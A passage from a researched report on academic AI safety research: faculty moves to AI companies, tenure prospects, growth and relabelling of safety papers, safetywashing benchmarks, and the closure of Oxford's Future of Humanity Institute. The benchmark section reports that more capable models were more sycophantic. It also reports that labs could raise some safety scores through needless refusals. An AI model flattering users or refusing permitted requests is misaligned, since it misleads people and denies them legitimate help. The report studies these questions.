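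Duvenaud has returned to Toronto. He worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, according to his CV, and led a team of five that designed tests to help the company keep the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for its own models. MATS's *David Duvenaud* describes this period as a sabbatical. He is now a co-director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, according to LawZero's *David Duvenaud*, so he has a more senior role at Toronto than before he left.

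Grosse still had both jobs in August 2026, when his University of Toronto page listed him as an associate professor, the holder of the chair, and a member of Anthropic's alignment science team. At Anthropic he traces how particular pieces of training data affect a model's behavior. The page doesn't show how he divides his time, which a PhD student who wants to study alignment at Toronto would need to know.

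More than two years into their five-year terms, neither man has resigned from the university. That is a better record than recent news about departures suggests, and it counts against the prediction that the strongest safety researchers will leave universities altogether. But Toronto has kept Grosse partly by sharing him with a company. It would also have had both men as associate professors of computer science without the chairs, so it is hard to tell whether the chairs made any difference.

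### Whether leave brings knowledge back

Universities that let professors work for AI companies hope they will return with skills that nobody can learn on a campus. Gonzalez described the ideal as a cycle in which professors gain technical experience in industry and return to teach their students what they learned.

Duvenaud is a good example. A year after leaving Anthropic, he gave a public lecture at Toronto on testing language models for dangerous capabilities, a topic close to his work at the company (University of Toronto, *Distinguished Lecture Series*, 2025). He has since turned mainly to the question of how to keep governments and other institutions serving human interests once AI can do most of what people do. No company has an obvious reason to pay for that research, but the university gave him the freedom to do it.

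Scott Aaronson of UT Austin is perhaps an even better example, because his leave seems to have changed what he works on. He had worked mainly on what quantum computers can and cannot do. In 2024 he was on leave at OpenAI to study the theoretical foundations of AI safety, according to SXSW's speaker biography, *Scott Aaronson*. He now leads safety research at UT Austin under the three-year grant listed by Good Ventures, so the university gained a senior safety researcher without creating a post.

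The table shows what has happened to nine professors who joined AI companies.

| Professor | University | Company | Position, as last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | UT Austin | OpenAI | Back at the university |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Anthropic | Back at the university |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Anthropic | Works for both |
| Harvey Lederman | UT Austin | Anthropic | Joined in 2026, also teaching at New York University |
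| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | On sabbatical |
| Jared Kaplan | Johns Hopkins | Anthropic | On leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta | Joined in July 2026, future teaching unclear |
| Bo Li | Illinois | Meta | Joined in July 2026 |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | Anthropic | Leave became permanent |

Two of the nine have returned. Several left only in 2026 and may still return, but the names come mostly from news reports and personal pages, so they can't be used to estimate the typical return rate. In a larger study, Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the AI researchers who left universities stayed in industry over the next five years, so at most 30 percent came back in that time. Those figures include graduates who never meant to return, and a professor with a post waiting is more likely to go back. Even so, Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues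 now on leave at AI companies to stay there.

A leave can also last a long time. Jared Kaplan helped found Anthropic in 2021 and is now its chief science officer, but he remains on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins, according to BCG (2026). Few people would expect him to return to teaching. While a professor is away, the university usually keeps the post open or covers the teaching with temporary staff, so a long leave can harm a department more than a resignation.

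Joint posts reduce what universities lose when companies hire their professors, because the professors keep supervising students. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to let many established academics keep their university jobs at least part-time, according to Fortune (2025). Professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer. One at New York University thinks they have, and blames intense competition for talent.

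Second jobs in general were becoming more common among academic AI researchers before ChatGPT. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5 percent had more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016. Both figures are probably too low, since the data leave out most consulting. The share of these researchers' income from second jobs rose from 6.3 to 7.6 percent.

Joint posts have a particular drawback in AI safety because they make professors less independent. Even an honest professor who also works for Anthropic cannot credibly act as an independent judge of its models. But someone with access to those models can study problems that outsiders cannot see. A center could reasonably want one or two members with company jobs, but if most of its senior people had them, regulators would have good reason to seek independent advice elsewhere.

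Leave with a fixed end date seems better for a university, because the longer a professor stays at a company, the harder it becomes to give up the pay and computing power. Professors who return give up the company salary and are then free to criticize their former employer while they still remember how it works. Duvenaud spent about 16 months at Anthropic.

### The tenure decisions are still to come

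Grosse, Duvenaud and Aaronson were established professors before 2023. The new programs will eventually depend instead on the assistant professors whom universities have hired since then, and the test of the growth in this period is what happens to those hires.

An assistant professor who started in autumn 2024 will normally apply for tenure in 2029 and learn the result in the spring of 2030. The department asks senior scholars elsewhere for their opinion of the candidate's research, then votes, and committees and administrators above it make the final decision. Someone who is denied tenure usually has one more year in the job. Many universities let candidates delay their application by a year after the birth of a child, so some decisions will come in 2031.

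Ohio State's first group of hires will come up for tenure around 2032 if they started in autumn 2026 as planned. Professors who join in the last year of the university's hiring drive will come up around 2036. The philosophers applying for jobs now would start in 2027 and come up for tenure around 2033.

Tenure could be harder to get in AI safety. The field was small before 2023, so few senior academics can judge a candidate's work. Departments may turn to experts in machine learning or philosophy who don't think the problems are important. Much of the field's discussion also takes place on forums and company websites, which count for little in a tenure review. A young professor who wants to protect their chances will publish in ordinary journals and conferences, and may choose ordinary topics to get accepted there.

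Short grants add to the pressure. Someone who started in 2024 will probably need at least two in a row to keep a research group together until the review. If the second does not come, the professor keeps the salary but may have no students or postdoctoral researchers while the department is judging the work. An offer from a company would be hard to refuse at that point.

Some earlier signs will come in 2026–27, when many universities will hold third-year reviews of the assistant professors they hired in 2024. Professors can also resign at any time, and it will be informative to see whether a department that loses a safety researcher advertises for another. In 2029, Toronto must decide whether to reappoint Grosse and Duvenaud to their chairs or choose new holders.

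## Whether the research is new or relabelled

Professors publish long before they come up for tenure, so their papers are an earlier sign of what the new money and posts have changed. The main AI conferences now accept many times more AI safety papers than they did in 2020. Counting papers doesn't show how much of the research is new, because some describe work that nobody was doing before, while others may describe what the same people would have published anyway, with "safety" added to the abstract.

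### How to tell new work from a new name

The most direct test is to compare researchers' recent papers with their earlier ones. Someone who worked on image recognition until 2022 and now studies whether language models deceive their users, with different methods and references to a different literature, is doing new research. The research is relabelled if that person's recent papers use the old methods on the old problems and cite the same predecessors.

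Researchers have run tests of this kind on other parts of computer science. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) sorts each author's papers by year into AI, computer systems or theory, and records a move when the author's field changes. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares the topics of each author's papers from one period to the next, and finds that most people's topics change little. If that is also true in AI safety, a sudden rise in papers must come from new researchers, an unusual number of people changing subject, or relabelling. Nobody seems to have published such a study of safety researchers, which would be the best evidence on relabelling.

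A weaker test is to apply one definition of AI safety to every year. If the field had grown only because people began to count more work as safety, the growth would disappear under a fixed definition.

### Growth under a fixed definition

The growth is still visible in the yearly counts from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), a study mainly about how rarely safety research deals with racism. It examined 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programs between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO).

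| Year | Accepted papers | AI safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences nearly tripled in size, but this explains little of the increase. If the share of safety papers had stayed at its 2020 level, the conferences would have accepted about 99 of them in 2025. The fastest growth came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled.

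Silva defined safety fairly narrowly as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model sorted every paper by title and abstract into one of four classes (safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning) and kept doubtful cases in the safety class. A second model from the same family then checked the 3,172 safety papers and removed those in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182.

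To check the results, Silva gave samples to a model from a different developer. The two models made the same decision on whether to keep or drop a paper at the first stage 98 percent of the time. They agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety was a real aim of the paper, but most papers pass that test, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the study's authors read the papers on which the models disagreed about the safety aim and agreed with the original model's answer in 29 of 34 cases, but no second person checked those judgments. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in the field's share.

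Other studies find a similar trend. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) grouped AI papers by content and found that safety and robustness had grown fastest in recent years. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that publications on AI safety had been increasing since 2016, before ChatGPT was released.

Silva's method rules out relabelling in which the observer's definition gets looser over time, but not the kind the critics have in mind. The models received only titles and abstracts, and did not track authors from year to year. An old project could therefore pass both stages if a researcher rewrote its abstract to present safety as the main purpose.

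Under this definition, some people also become safety researchers without changing their methods. Silva counts attacks on language models as safety, but attacks on narrower image-recognition models as reliability. Someone who spent 2020 finding images that fooled a classifier and 2025 finding prompts that fooled a chatbot would count as a new safety researcher. That person is working on a new problem, since chatbots can help people do things an image classifier can't, but the skills and perhaps the whole research group already existed.

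The mix of subjects suggests that this has happened often. Papers on interpretability and related ways of understanding models fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while papers on attacking, defending, constraining and evaluating models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Theoretical work on the foundations of AI agents, one of the field's older specialties, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent because it barely grew during the boom, from about six papers in 2020 to eight in 2025.

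Most of the growth was also in subjects not closely related to the catastrophes that donors worry about. Over the six years, only 28 of the 2,182 conference papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on these topics, so the true share is probably higher.

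### Topics that fit more than one label

The number of safety papers depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition than Silva's, which included robustness and explainability. Silva compared the labels on papers that both studies covered. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller labelled safety, Silva's first stage classified only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics. Some of the disputed papers use the word "safety" in an unrelated technical sense, but many could reasonably carry either label. A center could therefore double or triple its apparent safety output without writing any new papers by choosing the broader definition.

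Safety also shares many topics with AI ethics, which makes up much of what universities call responsible AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of 35 labs and researchers. It found that both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, learn people's values and build better benchmarks, and how systems behave on data unlike their training data.

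Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers did neither to any real extent. Yet when one of them sorted the papers by the risks and remedies studied, 28 percent of the categories that fitted the unengaged safety papers came from the list drawn up for ethics. A professor who studies one of these shared topics could move between an ethics institute and a safety center without changing their research much.

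Some evidence suggests that researchers use both vocabularies. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51 percent had work that matched keywords from both fields. This does not show that they renamed anything, because the figure does not measure which vocabulary they used first, and a single paper that mentions both fairness and robustness is enough for an author to be counted.

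If many ethics researchers had renamed their work as safety, ethics should have shrunk as safety grew. Silva found that ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers, while the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics is therefore unlikely to be the main source of relabelled work. Reliability and ordinary machine learning are more plausible sources, especially for research on attacks and defenses, but Silva's yearly figures cover only safety and ethics.

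The people in the field are not all newcomers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 self-described safety or ethics researchers, 71 percent of them in academia. They had worked in the area for an average of 4.4 years, so many must have started before ChatGPT. But the survey recruited mainly from people at one conference who had published or held a senior position, which would tend to leave out newcomers.

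### What companies and universities published

Companies produced a large part of the growth. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a wider category than Silva's, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

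The companies' papers had far more influence, at least as measured by citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies had 119,845 citations, or 78 per paper, and the universities had 78,858, or 22 per paper. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper by its authors' affiliations, so a university with one of a paper's four authors was credited with a quarter of the paper and its citations.

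Citations are a poor measure of how much a paper contributes to safety. Researchers who use the companies' models cite the papers that describe them, whether or not they care about alignment. A few famous papers can also greatly change the totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total for all generative AI research by almost three-quarters. They also point out that citation counts do not measure originality, and that universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later refine.

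The choice of universities matters more for judging the new centers. The six universities were already strong in AI before 2023, and they do not include Texas, Maryland, Toronto or Oxford. The comparison therefore shows that universities publish a lot of safety research, but not that new institutions are responsible for it.

Companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Neither group paid much attention to harm after release. Strauss and colleagues searched for work on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found that it made up 6 percent of the universities' generative AI papers and 4 percent of the companies'. A center that studied how deployed systems affect patients or customers would be adding to a small body of research, though it would need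 data that companies rarely share.

### Safetywashing

Research on a new problem can still contribute little to safety if it measures the wrong thing. Almost 94 percent of the safety papers in Silva's count rely on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). If the score rises whenever a model gets more capable, a lab can report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and tests how many benchmarks allow it.

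They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They used the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models (the first principal component), which accounted for about 71 percent of it. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship, and -1 the reverse order. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with the capability score is hard to distinguish from a capability test.

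| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | -0.31 |
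| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make a weapon | -0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. Scores on others got worse as models improved. More capable models were more sycophantic, for example, and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

Even two measures of the same property can differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with general accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 70 right out of 100 questions it answers with 70 percent confidence. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation with general accuracy on a language test was 0.20. With the Brier score, a common alternative, it was 0.96. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error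 to a second term, which shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

Truthfulness and moral knowledge are still valuable if their benchmark scores correlate highly with capability, but the correlation suggests that they will improve anyway as models do, so safety researchers may be more useful elsewhere. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test can also be unrelated to capability.

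Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing. Companies want good publicity, people assume that anything a well-known safety researcher publishes is about safety, and applicants describe capability research as safety to win grants. Critics suspect universities of something similar to the third, but Ren and colleagues studied benchmark scores rather than grant applications, so they don't show how often this happens.

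Later studies support the warning, but they also show that not all safety tests closely track general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. Its safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with a popular measure of general ability. That fits the 2024 results, in which tests of what models tend to do correlated much less with capability than tests of what they know. Researchers can therefore avoid safetywashing by choosing their tests carefully.

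Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on the scoring method. They studied R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an AI agent's behavior from unsafe ones. The correlation with MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, was 0.71 for a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe.

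A worse problem is that R-Judge's main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so the program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of -0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The 2024 study's 26 models are a better basis than seven, but its exact figures might also change with a different set of models, and the models it tested are now old.

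"Safety" may not be a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight benchmarks and found three largely separate abilities, one of which was strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of needless refusals, so a lab could raise some safety scores by making its model less helpful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models alike, but benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety did not.

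*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model, because the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm. A center's claim to have made models "safer" therefore means little unless the center specifies the behavior and the test. A donor could reasonably ask a center to report how closely its results correlate with general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for new benchmarks.

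### What two new groups have produced

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at Cape Town promised research on problems such as election disinformation and surveillance. Its first visible product appears to be its master's fellowship, which is training rather than research, though the students may eventually publish.

The AI+Human Objectives Initiative in Austin, which set out to study alignment and how AI agents make decisions, has no publications page on its website. Anyone judging its output has to search 13 professors' papers and guess which papers the initiative made possible.

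The backgrounds of two members give a partial answer. Brad Knox was already leading a research theme on alignment at the university in September 2024, three months before Coefficient Giving's first known grant for his work with Christian Tarsney. His research is about safety in the ordinary sense, but the grant continued existing work. Scott Aaronson moved from quantum computing to AI safety during his leave at OpenAI. Neither man seems to have relabelled unrelated work in the way the critics would expect, but the initiative did not bring either of them into the field.

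It is early to expect more. A group that received its first grant in December 2024 would have had about five months to write and submit a paper to NeurIPS 2025. New students and postdoctoral researchers usually take longer than that to finish their first project.

### How much credit the new centers deserve

Given the dates, the new centers are unlikely to have caused the boom in safety papers. The number of papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers in 2023 or the first half of 2024. The Maryland and Oxford institutes opened in 2024 but did not list safety among their aims. Austin received its first known grant at the end of that year, and the networks in New York, Britain, Canada and China started after that.

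The new centers could have contributed only a little to the 2025 total. If all 13 members in Austin had each published four safety papers at these conferences that year, a generous assumption, they would have produced 52 of the 1,282 papers, or about 4 percent. Five groups that productive would account for a fifth. Most of the new centers are smaller, younger or mainly focused on something else, so their share was probably a few percent at most.

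Individual labs and companies must have written most of the rest. Some university labs had money from 2023 grant programs, such as the National Science Foundation's, which funded research without creating a center. Many others had something new to study, because after ChatGPT any computer scientist could test a capable language model. That would explain why research on attacks and defenses grew so much faster than theory, which didn't require such a model.

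Universities founded most of their centers after the research had begun to grow quickly, which suggests that the growth in papers helped to create the centers rather than the other way around. The research would probably continue if several of the centers closed. The papers of 2026 and 2027 will be a better test of what the centers add, because they will include the first results from the 60 projects that Britain's Alignment Project funded in February 2026.

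## What happens when a university or government withdraws support

Few of the new centers are old enough to have lost a funder or had a conflict with a host university, but several older ones have. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still had plenty of money when it closed in April 2024, with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

### The rise and closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

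The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other questions too broad for one discipline. James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, had given Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for a few FHI researchers for three years. The school Martin funded at Oxford later extended the funding.

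Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI at the start of 2006, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), that the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. From 2005 to 2016 it received a little over £4 million from Martin's school, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors.

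Donors gave FHI much more after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what FHI's main backers had given in its first eleven years. The donation behind it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed FHI. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

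The faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire as many people as the grant could have paid for. In 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history based on interviews with former staff, FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions, but by June 2022 it had no more people than in 2017. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned of the closure the following March, when an IT worker told him he would have to return his computer.

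FHI survived for about 16 years after its first three-year grant ended, but its staff's temporary contracts made it vulnerable. The faculty could close the institute by letting those contracts run out, which would not have worked with a department of permanent professors.

### What its members blame and what Oxford has said

Members of the Future of Humanity Institute mostly blame Oxford's administration for its closure. The institute's closing statement refers to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, even though the funder and the university had both already approved it.

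The delays also stopped some research. Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to expand it to warn the whole world about a second. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to replacing a retiring expert in ancient philosophy with another, while FHI wanted to change subjects quickly. Every former member Ough asked believed that the faculty imposed the freezes to stifle the institute's work, but Ough cites no document that confirms this.

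Some FHI staff think the institute made its relationship with Oxford worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of the offenses were small. Staff used Gmail instead of university email and traveled without risk assessments, and the faculty had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had canceled. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which staff said was poorly received.

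Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had started FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but argued that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, makes a similar criticism in Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). She thinks stubbornness is good in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that depends on university politics.

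Oxford has said very little about closing FHI. It stated that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It added that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. When Ough sent detailed questions, Oxford replied with the same statement, and the faculty's chair declined an interview. Bostrom reports that the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

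Many outsiders suspected that the institute closed instead because of a 1996 email in which Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email and apologized for it in January 2023. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and for months his colleagues could get no answers about the institute's future. Oxford concluded its investigation in August 2023, finding that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says Oxford told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email may have made the institute harder to defend, but it cannot have started the decline, because the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public.

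The two sides' explanations overlap. FHI's members complain that the faculty couldn't process their hires and grants, and Oxford's reported reason is that it couldn't manage the institute. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. When a donor greatly increases a center's budget, the host has more paperwork to handle and may come to see the center as a burden.

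Most of this evidence comes from people who lost their jobs or their institute, and Sandberg admits some bias in his history. Without the faculty's own account, it is impossible to tell how much its decision to close FHI was due to the difficulty of administering the institute and how much to the philosophers not valuing its research.

In 2019, FHI's members listed things that might destroy the institute, and many suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. They later discussed bringing in a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department or leaving the university. They did none of these things. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name.

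### What survived of FHI's work

FHI's AI governance group left early and has done better than the rest of the institute. It was FHI's largest team when it moved out of Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship in 2025, and former participants in its programs went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, according to GovAI.

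Other members scattered but mostly kept working on the same questions. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, an independent institute in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to develop safe AI. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, first worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which was founded with Martin's gift. By 2025 Ord and at least one other former colleague were at Forethought, a nonprofit based in Oxford but independent of the university.

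Oxford kept some research of this kind. The Martin School's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) says it received 80 submissions for a workshop on technical AI governance that it held at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. But FHI's two-year posts for young researchers and its scholarships for Oxford doctoral students ended when the institute closed. GovAI's fellowships are much shorter and do not lead to a degree. Closing a center may harm training more than research, since established researchers can take their ideas to a new employer.

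FHI's most successful team, GovAI, grew after it left Oxford, which gives some support to people who think universities are the wrong place for urgent work. But GovAI spent its first four years inside Oxford, where it could recruit students and use the university's name. It might have struggled to attract staff and donors as an unknown nonprofit in 2017.

### Two other institutes in the same faculty

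The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a more conventional neighbor of FHI. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, including by reducing risks from AI. They published widely in peer-reviewed journals, held 20 academic workshops, and ran an economics program whose graduates went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and the London School of Economics.

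In 2024 Ough pointed to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as proof that an institute like the Future of Humanity Institute could survive in the philosophy faculty if it was "more academically legible". GPI published in journals that philosophers respect, but it closed at the end of July 2025 after seven and a half years. Its farewell page gives no reason, so the cause could have been money, a decision by its own leaders or trouble with the university.

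At least one former GPI researcher now works in a newer program. Christian Tarsney, who appears on GPI's list of staff publications, co-leads the AI safety project in Austin.

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, in the same faculty as FHI, has fared better. It was created with part of a £150 million gift that the American financier Stephen Schwarzman made in 2019, mainly for a new humanities building. Oxford launched the Human-Centered AI Lab as part of the institute less than four months after closing FHI. Because the two sound alike, Ough assumes that the university meant the lab to replace FHI, with an entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. Oxford has not said so.

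The ethics institute has two advantages that FHI lacked: its gift included capital funding, and the lab's director has an endowed professorship. A university is unlikely to abandon a subject for which a donor has given it a building. The institute's research is also closer to what philosophers normally do, so it probably causes less friction. Three institutes are too few to determine which difference matters more.

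### Northwestern's center after its three years

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern University resembles the newer centers more closely because it started with one sponsor and a short commitment. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety organization, promised it $7 million over three years and agreed to help run it, according to Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022). The partnership began in February 2022, so the money was due to end in early 2025.

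CASMI used much of its budget to fund other people's research. It started with projects at six universities in spring 2022. By late 2024 it was supporting work at about ten, according to UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award*. CASMI was one of 22 winners from 350 nominations, and the sponsor's interim president praised its work.

Since then the signs have been mixed. CASMI posted eight news items in November 2024 and two in December. In June 2026 its events calendar was empty, and in July the newest item on its news page was still from December 2024. But the program of a May 2025 forum listed the computer scientist Kristian Hammond as CASMI's director (MDS-Rely's *2025 Chicago Summer Forum*). In *Riding the AI Wave*, an article in Northwestern's magazine that autumn, Hammond said that CASMI was funding a dozen projects (Morris, 2025). In June 2026 the center's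 website still named UL Research Institutes as its sponsor.

Neither partner appears to have announced a renewal or a closure. The sponsor may have renewed its support quietly, or the projects may have had extra time to spend the remaining money. The website could also have stayed online after most of the work stopped. The lack of new items on the news page is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the 2024 items were Hammond's short comments on the week's AI news, which could have ended if one communications employee left.

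Still, a center that had received a large new grant would normally announce it. Most likely, CASMI has shrunk and is finishing its existing projects. This would fit the critics' prediction that spending stops when the first grant ends but the center keeps its name. That can happen without a formal decision, and a center with no staff costs a university almost nothing.

Hammond's job does not depend on the outcome. He has taught at Northwestern since 1998, holds an endowed chair in computer science and directs the university's master's program in AI. He can keep teaching students about AI's harms without CASMI, but he would need another funder to support researchers at other universities.

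### How often research centers survive

Three or four cases are too few to show how often centers fail, especially since FHI attracted attention partly because it closed. A better base rate comes from Williams and Lewis, who studied every American engineering center whose NSF funding had ended, including those that had failed, and found that 27 of 33 still existed.

NSF tells the engineering centers from the start that they will eventually have to sustain themselves. A center can compete for a second round of funding only if it substantially changes its vision. Williams and Lewis sent the directors two online questionnaires and followed up with interviews and emails. Well over 70 percent replied, according to the copy of the study on the ERC Association's website. Directors of closed centers had less reason to answer, so the replies may make it look as if centers fared somewhat better after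 NSF funding ended than they did.

The survival rate also depends on what counts as surviving. The ERC Association's *Overall Program Management System* gives a rate of 83 percent, possibly from the same survey, counting centers that supported themselves and kept "some or most" of their original features, which included research and teaching in partnership with industry. A center that had dropped much of its program could therefore still count.

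Even among the successful centers, some lost as much as 90 percent of their funding after NSF support ended, while others' budgets grew as much as tenfold, according to the ERC Association's *Life After NSF*. Basic research, undergraduate programs, outreach to schools and underrepresented groups, and the center's own staff were most at risk. Whether they continued depended largely on how much the university valued them. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* warns that many or most of a center's education programs will probably end unless the university and industry keep paying.

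Much of what donors want from an AI safety center is basic research and student training. A center could therefore count as surviving by the engineering centers' standard and still lose most of what made it worth funding. FHI arguably still met that standard in 2022, two years into its hiring freeze.

AI safety centers will probably survive less often than the engineering centers did, partly because their grants are much shorter. The engineering centers had also won a national competition, so they were probably stronger than average to begin with.

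The engineering centers could also turn to industry, because manufacturers have a reason to pay for research that improves their products. An AI safety center's natural industrial partners are the AI companies, so a center that wants to stay independent of them has fewer possible funders when its first grant ends.

The engineering study covers centers whose outside money stopped, but FHI closed with money unspent because it lost its host's support. A donor who wants a center to last should therefore look at its contracts, its standing in the university and the host's ability to administer the grant, as well as its next source of funds.

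### When governments change their priorities

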